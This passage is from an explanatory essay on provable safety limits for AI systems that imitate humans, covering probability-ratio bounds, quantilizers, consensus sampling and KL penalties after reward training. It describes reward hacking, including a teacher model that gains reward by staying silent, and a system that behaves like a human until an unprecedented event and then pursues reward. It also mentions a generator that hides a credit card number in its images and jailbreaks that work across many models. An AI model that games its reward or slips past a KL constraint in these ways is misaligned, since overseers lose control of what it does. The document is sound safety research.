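Imagine listing every possible course of action from the first step to the last, and comparing how likely each one is under the imitator and under some reference group of humans. Say that none is more than c times as likely under the imitator. A disaster is a set of these courses, namely all those that lead to it. The imitator's chance of causing the disaster is the sum of its probabilities for the courses in the set. Each of these is at most c times the human figure, so the whole sum is too:

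P(disaster under the imitator) ≤ c × P(disaster under the humans)

If the humans would cause a disaster once in a billion runs and c is 3, the imitator would cause it at most three times in a billion. The limit applies to every disaster, including those that nobody has thought of, because the proof doesn't rely on a list of disasters.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies the same one-line proof to copyright. Its "disaster" is a model producing a near copy of a protected work, and its reference is a model trained without that work. The paper writes c as 2 to the power k, where k is a number of bits.

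When an imitator acts in the world, a course of events also includes the world's responses. If the world responds to the imitator as it would to a person, these responses have the same probabilities for both and cancel out. If people trust the imitator more than they would trust a human, or attack it more often, the limit may not hold.

The limit is also only relative to a model that never saw the protected text in training. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a protected text and asks for it back. Even that model would print the text, so the limit permits this. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the limit and still enable word-for-word copying. Similarly, an imitator with a c of 1 will do harm in any situation where the reference humans would.

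Ordinary next-word training doesn't guarantee a small c. If 1% of the behaviour of a perfect model of the hundred givers is replaced with something none of them would ever do, its average penalty rises only from 1.46 to 1.47 bits, but c becomes infinite. The safety argument needs a limit on what a model adds to human behaviour, and next-word training barely penalizes such additions.

A small average difference isn't enough either, even when measured in the right direction. Vyas and colleagues prove a second version of the limit for the KL divergence of the model from its reference, with an extra term δ, the chance that the ratio of their probabilities is unusual. If δ is one in a thousand, this version gives no useful limit on a disaster that humans would cause once in a billion runs. Further training for reward makes the problem worse. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter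 and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping a system close to a learned imitator may not control it.

### Applying the limit to each target

| Perfect imitator of | Compared with | c |
|---|---|---|
| A population, by a fixed draw | The population | 1 |
| A population, by stepwise draws | The population | Can be infinite |
| The mean response, where nobody gives it | The population | Infinite |
| Ruth's most common gift on 100 days | Ruth | About 5 billion |
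| Ruth | Ruth | 1 |
| Ruth | The hundred givers | Up to 100 |

A fixed draw produces every course of action exactly as often as the population does, so no disaster becomes more likely.

An imitator that copies a new person at each step can combine safe habits into a dangerous one. In an imaginary plant, half the operators always switch off a pump and then open a valve in the next room. The other half leave the pump running and the valve shut. The imitator copies a randomly chosen operator at each step, so in a quarter of its runs it leaves the pump running and opens the valve. If that combination causes an explosion, those runs explode and the operators' never do, so no finite c exists.

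The figure of 5 billion for the modal imitator comes from the earlier arithmetic on Ruth's gifts. Imitating only the most common response can be dangerous when safety depends on a person's responses varying, even if it seems harmless for gifts. Suppose a slow gas leak sets off a faint alarm every night. A night guard ignores the alarm on 80% of nights and checks it on the others, independently each night, so she is almost certain to check it within 100 nights. A modal imitator of the guard would never check it.

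In a one-off choice, though, choosing the mode removes rare bad acts. This is better than the limit requires, since c is only a maximum. The benefit can disappear over many steps, as in the night guard example.

The last two rows of the table concern a named person. If Ruth does something with probability p, a randomly chosen member of the group of a hundred givers does it with probability at least p/100, so c is at most 100 when the reference is the whole group. For the population of the world, the same reasoning gives a c of about 8 billion, which is too large to be useful. People can therefore infer almost nothing about a copy of Ruth from the safety of humans in general, and have to judge the copy on Ruth's own record.

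Ruth's record can support only a modest claim. If she has been through 1,000 comparable situations without doing harm, we can be 95% confident that her rate of harm in such situations is below about 0.3%. Her record can't show that the rate is as low as one in a million, and it includes no situations like having control over humanity.

### A million imitators

Developers usually run a successful system more than once. In a hypothetical population, one person in a thousand would do serious harm in a certain job half the time, and everyone else never would. A company needs a million imitators for the job. It can independently pick a random person for each imitator to imitate throughout, or pick one person at random and make a million copies of her imitator.

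| | A million fixed draws | A million copies of one random person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of at least one | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| Typical number if any occur | About 500 | About 500,000 |

The expected number is the same because each imitator, considered alone, has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing harm. With independent draws, the chance that none of the million does harm is about 1 in 10²¹⁷. If the million are copies, they all imitate the same person, and that person is harmless 999 times out of 1,000.

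Which option is safer depends on how many imitators must act harmfully to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, for example because any single imitator could release a deadly virus, the copies are far safer. If it takes 10,000 acting harmfully together, the draws are safer, because the number of harmful draws will almost always be close to 500, while the copies still carry the 0.1% risk.

This matters for Cohen and Hutter's second premise, that very few humans would accept extinction. The premise is reassuring about one randomly chosen imitator, but with a million independent draws, it can be almost certain that at least one would accept extinction. The limit with a c of 1 still holds, but the comparison is with a million randomly chosen people in the same job, and societies don't usually fill dangerous jobs at random.

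### Vetting

Vetting helps copies of one person more than it helps independent draws. If a test catches 90% of harmful people and wrongly rejects 10% of harmless ones, about one in 9,000 of those who pass is harmful. The risk from a million copies of one person then falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. The expected number of harms from a million fixed draws falls from 500 to 56, so at least one harm is still almost certain. To bring the chance of any harm below 1%, the test could miss at most about one in 50,000 harmful people, even if it wrongly rejected nobody.

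Removing people from the population also changes the target, but it weakens the limit only slightly if few people are removed. If 90% of people pass the filter, no behavior can become more than 1/0.9 times as common as before, so c is 1.11. The same formula applies to any filter on people, so a filter that let through only one person in a thousand would have a c of up to 1,000 compared with the original population.

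Developers can also test the copy itself. In this example, a harmful person would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 20 realistic trials without doing harm. After 20 clean trials, the chance that the chosen person is harmful falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. Testing a million different draws this way would take 20 million trials. However, the trials can't detect someone who would do harm only with real power over others.

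### Shared failures and human checks

People guard against one another's failures partly by requiring several people to agree. Suppose 10% of people would always approve a certain dangerous order, the rest never would, and a rule requires three signatures. Three people chosen at random would all sign one time in a thousand, while three copies of one randomly chosen person would all sign one time in ten. The copies always make the same decision, so the second and third signatures add no protection.

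Fixed draws keep more of the protection, but a million draws from one model are less independent than a million people, because they all run on the same network and a flaw in it can affect every imitated person at once. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) points out that some jailbreak prompts work on many models, even from different developers. Such a prompt could make thousands of imitated people misbehave in the same hour, which no message could do to thousands of real people.

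These checks are part of why the first premise is true. Anyone trying to rule the world has needed soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom could refuse, and time, during which others could notice or he could die. The participant who answered Matthew expected similar checks on AI, since there would be many imitators and none would become all-powerful overnight. That is plausible if the imitators copy many different people, work at human speed and depend on real people for some steps. But copies of one person that run a thousand times faster may behave exactly as she would and still escape the checks that kept people like her from taking control.

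### An imitator that asks for help

The limit described so far applies to perfect imitators. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that starts out knowing nothing about the demonstrator. When it is unsure, it asks her to act, which limits the harm from its ignorance.

The imitator considers many possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities each time she chooses an action. It then keeps a set of the most probable models. A model belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models at least as probable, including itself. A smaller α admits more models and makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

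If the imitator is considering two models of Ruth, it might calculate:

| | Gives 0 | Gives 50 | Asks Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | – |
| Second model | 40% | 60% | – |
| Imitator | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The first model is right. When the imitator asks, Ruth gives nothing 20% of the time, which adds 4 percentage points to the imitator's own 20%, for a total of 24%, or 1.2 times the true figure. In general, if the true model is in the set, an action can be at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, where θ is the probability of asking.

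These factors multiply over a long run. If the imitator kept asking 20% of the time for 100 steps, c could reach 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. The guarantee therefore depends on the imitator asking less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does by showing that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum, however long the run. The imitator can still keep asking forever, but at a falling rate.

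Their Theorem 5 then puts an upper bound on the probability of any bad event. If the event has a tiny probability p under the demonstrator, the bound over t steps is very roughly t²s ÷ (ln(1/p))³. The constant s is larger when there are more possible actions, when the imitator is more cautious (a smaller α), and when the true model was given a lower probability at the start. The bound approaches zero as p does.

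But the bound approaches zero extremely slowly. Making an event ten times rarer under the demonstrator adds only 2.3 to the logarithm, so a far safer demonstrator may hardly improve the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues attribute this partly to strange events in which the imitator asks for help much more often than expected. Their proof bounds how often the imitator asks on average, and that average may be misleading when a rare event occurs.

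The toy example with the travel agency and its fussy clients shows the weakness. The imitator considered about half a million models, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times, and no client quit. Clients wanted a restaurant on only about 12,300 steps per run, so the imitator asked about 4% as many times as there were real requests. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-fitting model gave one recommendation a 22% probability, but the imitator used 11%, the lowest probability from any model in its set.

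That is a good practical result, but Theorem 5 guarantees almost nothing here. If all the models start equally probable, t²s is about 2 × 10⁵⁹. For the theorem's limit to fall below 100%, the event's probability under the demonstrator would have to be smaller than 1 divided by a number with about 27 quintillion digits. Earlier theory had no such guarantee for a world that never resets, and the theorem is best understood as a proof that one can exist.

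It also rests on several assumptions:

- The true demonstrator must be among the models that the imitator considers. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic.
- The world and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.
- Someone must choose α well, which means estimating how much probability the imitator initially gives to the true model.

Even then, the true model can drop out of the set, and Theorem 5 doesn't cover what happens afterwards. In the toy example, the chance that it drops out is at most about 5 in a billion. A disaster that the demonstrator would cause once in a trillion runs could therefore be thousands of times more likely when the imitator acts instead.

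Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later found a similar pattern in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In general, a learner either constantly asks its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that a standard algorithm could learn in a setting where catastrophe isn't possible, the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

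### Who answers the questions?

In Cohen and colleagues' theory, the demonstrator can be a committee, a random process or a person who acts on intuition. The theorem guarantees some resemblance to the demonstrator in each case.

The rota matters because the demonstrator is a stepwise draw if whoever is on duty answers each question. The imitator of the plant operators could then learn to leave the pump running and open the valve, and this would count as success under the theorem because the demonstrator does the same. To imitate the full spread safely, the developers should pick one person at random for each run and have that person answer every question in it. Each run then has a single coherent demonstrator, and over many runs the imitators reflect the population.

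### Acting only as everyone might

For each action, Cohen and colleagues take the minimum probability over hypotheses about one demonstrator. Taking the minimum over members of a group instead gives a fourth target, besides one person, the average and the full spread. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any member would give it, and asks or stops with the remaining probability.

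| | Gives 0 | Gives 20 | Gives 50 | Asks or stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 0% | 80% | – |
| Second person | 50% | 10% | 40% | – |
| Third person | 30% | 20% | 50% | – |
| Minimum | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The imitator never gives 20 dollars, because Ruth never would. Over many steps, its probability of completing a particular sequence of actions without help is the product of these minimums, which can't exceed the product of any one person's probabilities. So c is 1 compared with every member of the group at once, and the imitator is no more likely to cause a disaster without help than the safest member would be. For harm in the tail, this guarantee is much stronger than a fixed draw can offer, because the imitator on its own will never do something that even one person in the group would never do.

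The drawback is that the imitator often asks instead of acting. Each of the hundred givers with fixed habits always gives one amount, and the amounts differ between givers, so every amount has a minimum probability of zero and the imitator always asks. Even when people mostly agree, the imitator rarely gets through a long task without asking. If the minimums total 95% at each step, it completes 100 steps without asking only 0.6% of the time. When it does ask, that step carries the risks of the person who answers.

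Vyas and colleagues avoid stopping by rescaling the minimums of two models' probabilities so that they add up to 1. For the three givers, this produces 0 a third of the time and 50 two thirds of the time, and raises c to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. In one of their examples, two models trained on separate data each print a different memorised text half the time and otherwise agree. The rescaled minimum never prints either text, and c is only 2.

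The closest published method to this fourth target is Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling. They designed it for AI models, but the mathematics also works for models of people. A pure minimum gives every member a veto, so one stubborn or malicious member can force the system to stop every time. Consensus sampling instead draws an output from a random member and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that members assign to it, divided by the average across all members. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it stops.

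The risk is then at most R times the average risk of the safest s members, and nobody has to know who those members are. In a group of a hundred people that might include five dangerous ones, s could be 95, and those five couldn't raise the limit however badly they behaved.

Kalai and colleagues tried this with three image generators, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a generator at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling gave none in 30 prompts. It failed to return a picture 37% of the time when allowed one attempt, but never when allowed four. The test was small, and detection was easy because the unsafe generator was certain to produce its own pictures and the others were very unlikely to produce them. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a way to identify and exclude models that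 are unsafe for a particular task.

This target is harder to use for long outputs because two people rarely write the same page, and the overlap between even harmless models can shrink exponentially with length. The overlap is much greater for yes-or-no decisions, so this target may suit an imitator that approves or rejects plans better than one that writes them. The guarantee also applies to one output at a time, so small risks accumulate with repeated use. If every member shares a blind spot, the minimum has it too.

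Imitating the minimum removes rare good acts along with rare bad ones, though less completely than imitating the mode. If nine people in ten would obey an illegal order and one would refuse, an imitator of the most common response obeys. An imitator of the minimum does neither and asks instead, which may be the best available result. But the mathematics treats stopping as safe, which is sometimes wrong. If a patient stops breathing and three doctors would each begin with a different treatment, an imitator that does only what all three might do leaves the patient untreated while it waits for an answer.

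## What happens when an imitator is then optimised for reward

Few of the AI systems people use today are pure imitators, because post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a correct proof or a reply that raters like. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million processor hours for one family of models, or 17% of the total computing, excluding offline data generation. The paper predicts that this share will grow as models reason for longer and use more tools.

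*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the most efficient share rose with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Those models are tiny, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling up reinforcement learning thin. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training and reinforcement learning alone.

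Reward training weakens the safety argument for imitation in two ways, although its share of computing doesn't measure how far a model has moved from human behaviour. First, Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes that an imitator is no more capable than the people it copies, but Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do however long they spent on an answer. Second, the limit c on how much more likely the imitator is than the humans to take any course of action no longer holds, because reward training makes some courses of action much more likely and ordinary training puts no ceiling on the increase.

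### Picking at random from the best human-like actions

A quantilizer does have a ceiling. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The system starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected reward, and picks one at random from the best fraction, q.

In the earlier company example, a randomly chosen person would do serious harm with probability 0.0005. If an imitator of the full spread writes 10,000 work plans, about five are harmful. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the 100 plans with the highest expected reward and picks one of them.

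In the worst case, all five harmful plans are among the 100, and the chance of disaster is 5%. If reward is unrelated to harm, the chance stays at 0.05%. A system that always took the top plan would cause harm whenever a harmful plan ranked first.

In general, each plan is either excluded or becomes 1/q times as likely, so c is at most 1/q. For an imitator of a vetted person who would cause a disaster one time in a million, a q of 0.01 limits the chance of disaster to 0.01%, which is 500 times lower than the limit for the population.

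That is a strong reason to start from a vetted person, but only if the one-in-a-million figure is right. Ruth's clean record could support a limit of 0.3%, which becomes 30% when multiplied by 100.

MIRI reports that no other strategy with the same limit on harm earns more expected reward than a quantilizer. If no action may become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the imitator, the best policy is to raise the highest-scoring actions to that limit, starting from the top, until the probabilities add up to one. A quantilizer also tends to avoid solutions that people would find bizarre. If asked to reduce cancer rates, it is unlikely to do so by spreading another fatal disease, even if its designers forgot to penalise that.

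### Which humans to start from

All this depends on the starting distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and asks where a trusted heap would come from.

The imitation targets differ in how many actions there are to select from. An imitator of the most common response offers only one action, so reward has no effect. Reward also has little effect on a very accurate imitator of one person. If brain recordings let it predict Ruth's next action with near certainty, as the uploading proposal intends, the best 1% of her likely actions is the action she was going to take anyway. An imitator of the full spread offers the widest choice, including the actions of the rare people who would do harm.

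A quantilizer can change behaviour a lot even in a small choice. If the reward is money saved, the best 1% of Ruth's actions all consist of giving nothing, so the quantilizer never gives anything. This makes her rarer choice five times as likely, well within the permitted factor of 100.

For short outputs, a quantilizer is easy to approximate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. A developer could also draw 100 answers from an imitator and use the one with the highest reward. That answer can be a disaster only if at least one of the 100 is, so the chance of disaster is again at most 100 times the chance for a single answer. Stronger optimisation takes more samples, about a million per choice for a q of one in a million. In a reply to a reader of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, a co-author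 of a piece on risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Developers may not want a system that optimises less strongly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses methods for building one and concludes that they would significantly reduce performance across the board and probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

### Why repeated choices weaken the limit

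Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a person takes each of them 1% of the time, independently. She would cause the disaster once in a million runs. A quantilizer that chose separately at each step, with a q of 0.01, could take all three actions every time if they had the highest expected reward. It can make each action up to 100 times as likely as it is for the person, so it can make the whole sequence up to a million times as likely.

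Choosing between complete plans keeps the factor at 100, but many tasks depend on events that nobody can plan for. The risk also builds up when a company makes one choice after another. At 5% per plan, 20 independent plans have a 64% chance of including at least one disaster, compared with 0.2% at the vetted person's rate of 0.01%. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

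*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a different way to deal with long sequences, in which developers never update the system based on outcomes beyond a short horizon. This removes the incentive to learn elaborate long-term schemes. The paper cites a 2025 study by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kind of training, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step, prevented language models from gaming their reward over several steps.

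### Penalising distance from the imitator

A more common method is to subtract from the reward a penalty based on the trained system's KL divergence from the original imitator. Cohen and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models were trained this way, though that may have changed since.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty does. Without it, the best possible policy puts all its probability on whichever output has the highest reward. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so reward training on its own can't preserve the spread of human responses. With the penalty, the ideal result is the original distribution, reweighted:

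new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty and a result closer to the original.

Suppose a charity takes an imitator of the hundred givers and trains it further with a reward of one point per dollar given and a β of 10. The weight for giving nothing is 1, while the weights for giving 20, 50 and 100 dollars are about 7, 148 and 22,026. None of the hundred people ever gives all 100 dollars. The table compares a perfect model of them with one that mistakenly assigns that gift a probability of 0.1%.

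| | Gives 0 | Gives 20 | Gives 50 | Gives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, before reward | 40% | 15% | 45% | 0% |
| Perfect model, after reward | 0.6% | 1.6% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Imperfect model, before reward | 40.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 0.1% |
| Imperfect model, after reward | 0.4% | 1.2% | 73.9% | 24.4% |

The perfect model never gives 100 dollars, however large the reward, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. The imperfect model does so almost a quarter of the time, and halving β to 5 raises this to 98%.

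An error this small would barely affect the loss in next-word training, and the penalty for diverging from the imperfect model can be small even when the optimised system's divergence from the givers is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that two policies can both be close to a third in KL divergence while one is infinitely far from the other, so keeping a system close to a model of people doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the people themselves.

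### Leftover doubt in new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would still have enough uncertainty for a reward-seeking system to exploit.

Their imitator assigns a probability to every computer program that could be producing the demonstrator's actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial probability, and programs lose probability when they predict badly. For every program that fits the demonstrator so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event E happens, then does whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.

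If E has never happened, both programs have made exactly the same predictions, so no evidence can have favoured the first over the second. If the extra rule takes 20 bits, the second program is still about a millionth as probable as the first. When E happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of roughly one in a million to the human starting to maximise reward. A system trained for reward can do so with certainty, and its KL divergence from the imitator will be about 14 nats, or 20 bits.

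Theorem 1 gives the general result that, in an unprecedented situation, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. This limit depends on how much code it takes to describe the reward, the event and a planner, and on how close to the maximum the policy gets. It doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrator is. Once the system has switched to maximising reward, it can continue indefinitely without adding to the KL divergence.

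More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the shortest description of an unprecedented event gets longer, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. This means there is nearly always a simple unprecedented event still to come, such as the system's trillionth action. A reward-seeking system could imitate people perfectly until that event, using none of its KL budget, and then switch to pursuing reward. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

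Whether this is a practical danger depends on the size of the budget. Cohen and colleagues say the planner's code is small but don't give its length. If the whole rule took 500 bits, switching would use about 347 nats, far more than a strict budget would allow. But a budget of 0.01 nats per word would add up to that in about 35,000 words, so a penalty that looks strict for each word may be loose over a long task.

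### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether real language models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model also played the student. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Conversations lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

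A fixed penalty didn't work well. Either it stopped affecting the system's behaviour once the system found a high-reward strategy, or the system never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the teacher so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, but it uses very few tokens, so many more exchanges fit into a conversation. If a proper exchange takes 40 tokens, six fit and earn at most 6 points, whereas 32 empty exchanges of 8 tokens each would earn 16. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges.

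With a limit of 10 nats, the optimised model couldn't force silence, but it used most of that allowance to make silence more likely, with moderate success. In both cases, most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself gives more of them a high probability, so continuing adds almost no divergence. This resembles the switch in the theorem, where the system diverges once to enter a pattern and can then stay in it.

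Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the more optimised teacher, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

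Making conversations longer without raising the total budget lowered the average divergence per token, but empty replies stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20.

A budget of 10 nats lets a system always do something that the base model does in about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that as many as one in 22,000 human teachers would keep answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. But this is a guess about the training data, which they didn't measure. Blank dialogue templates and badly copied transcripts could make silence more common in text than in classrooms.

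They acknowledge other limits too. The experiment doesn't confirm the theorem directly, because current systems are too weak to show the full failure. Silence was a simple strategy, but not because it earned the most reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal strategies tend to be simple. The theorem also concerns an idealised learner that nobody can build. They do cite Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that the true quality of a system's behaviour rose and then fell as training for an imperfect reward took it further from its base model.

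The experiment is better evidence for the modest conclusion that a small total divergence can hide a large change in behaviour. The online post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is more hopeful, noting that modern methods limit how much a system's action probabilities change in each update, which should make wildly unexpected strategies rarer. But many small updates can add up to a large change. One commenter replied that the penalty mostly affects sentences and does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating.

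### Other ways to measure closeness

Total variation distance works less well than KL divergence as a limit on an optimised system. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a system maximises reward within a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the system starts as a perfect copy of trustworthy people. Moving 1% of the probability to an action uses up the same amount of the limit whether people take that action every day or never, so the system moves as much probability as it can to the action with the highest expected reward.

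The next table gives the highest chance of disaster that each of three limits would allow, for three rates at which the humans cause disasters. Each limit is just loose enough to permit a quantilizer with a q of 0.01.

| Limit on the optimised system | Humans: never | Humans: one in a million | Humans: one in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than 100 times as likely | 0% | 0.01% | 5% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 0% | 38% | 69% |
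| Total variation of at most 0.99 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A limit on KL divergence has a great advantage over one on total variation, because it rules out anything the humans would never do. But it limits only an average, so it allows much larger increases in the chance of rare disasters than the quantilizer's ceiling does. Even a perfect imitator of a vetted person would need a very tight KL limit if that person had a small but nonzero chance of causing a disaster.

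### Human variety and the model's ignorance

In the charity example, the 0.1% probability of giving away everything was a modelling error. If one giver in a thousand really did this, a perfect model would assign it the same 0.1%, and reward training would increase it to the same 24.4%. We can't tell from the probabilities whether the behaviour is an error or real, but the two cases need different remedies.

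Some rare behaviour comes from real people in the population. More data won't remove it, but developers can exclude those people by vetting or by choosing a different target. Rare behaviour can also come from the imitator's uncertainty about whom it is copying. The imitator then assigns some probability to hypothetical people, some of whom would do things that no real person in the population would. Vetting doesn't help here because there is nobody to exclude. More data about the same situation would reduce the uncertainty, but no such data exists for an unprecedented situation.

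Choosing one vetted person can therefore reduce the first problem and worsen the second. Ruth supplies far less data than a population does, which was already a problem for the personal chess models. Quantilizers have this problem too. If a learned model of Ruth wrongly gives a disaster a 0.1% probability, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 can raise that to 10%, even if Ruth would never cause one.

Johnson and colleagues' method of using pairs of answers can separate disagreement from ignorance in familiar situations, but it is not guaranteed to work in situations where nobody has given an answer yet.

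### Staying close to a cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that asks for help. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. They summarise this as changing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

In the charity example, suppose one plausible model gives the 100-dollar gift a probability of 0.1%, and another, which is correct, gives it zero. An ordinary imitator averages the two, so it mistakenly gives the gift some probability. The cautious imitator uses the lower figure, zero, which no finite reward can increase.

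If the true model is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering the probabilities in the base can only increase a system's divergence from it, so any system within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

This deals with ignorance but doesn't rule out anything the demonstrator would really do. The optimised system won't attempt anything she would never attempt. But if she would do something once in a million times, a KL budget of 4.6 nats could still let the system do it 38% of the time. Adding a quantilizer's 100-fold ceiling to the cautious imitator would reduce that to 0.01% for actions the system takes without help, at least if the ceiling applied to the whole course of action. The choice of demonstrator therefore matters more after reward training than before it.

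Caution also limits what the system can do. In a new situation, the plausible models may differ so much that no action is close enough to the base, and the system has to stop or ask a human. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow somewhat better than human performance, but not the best an unrestricted system could achieve.

The largest obstacle is computation. The cautious imitator has to track too many possible models for anyone to run it exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that a first step might be to train several networks separately and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. But they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the networks cover all the important possibilities. Networks trained on the same text could easily make the same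 error in a situation not covered by that text, and even the lowest probability would then be too high.
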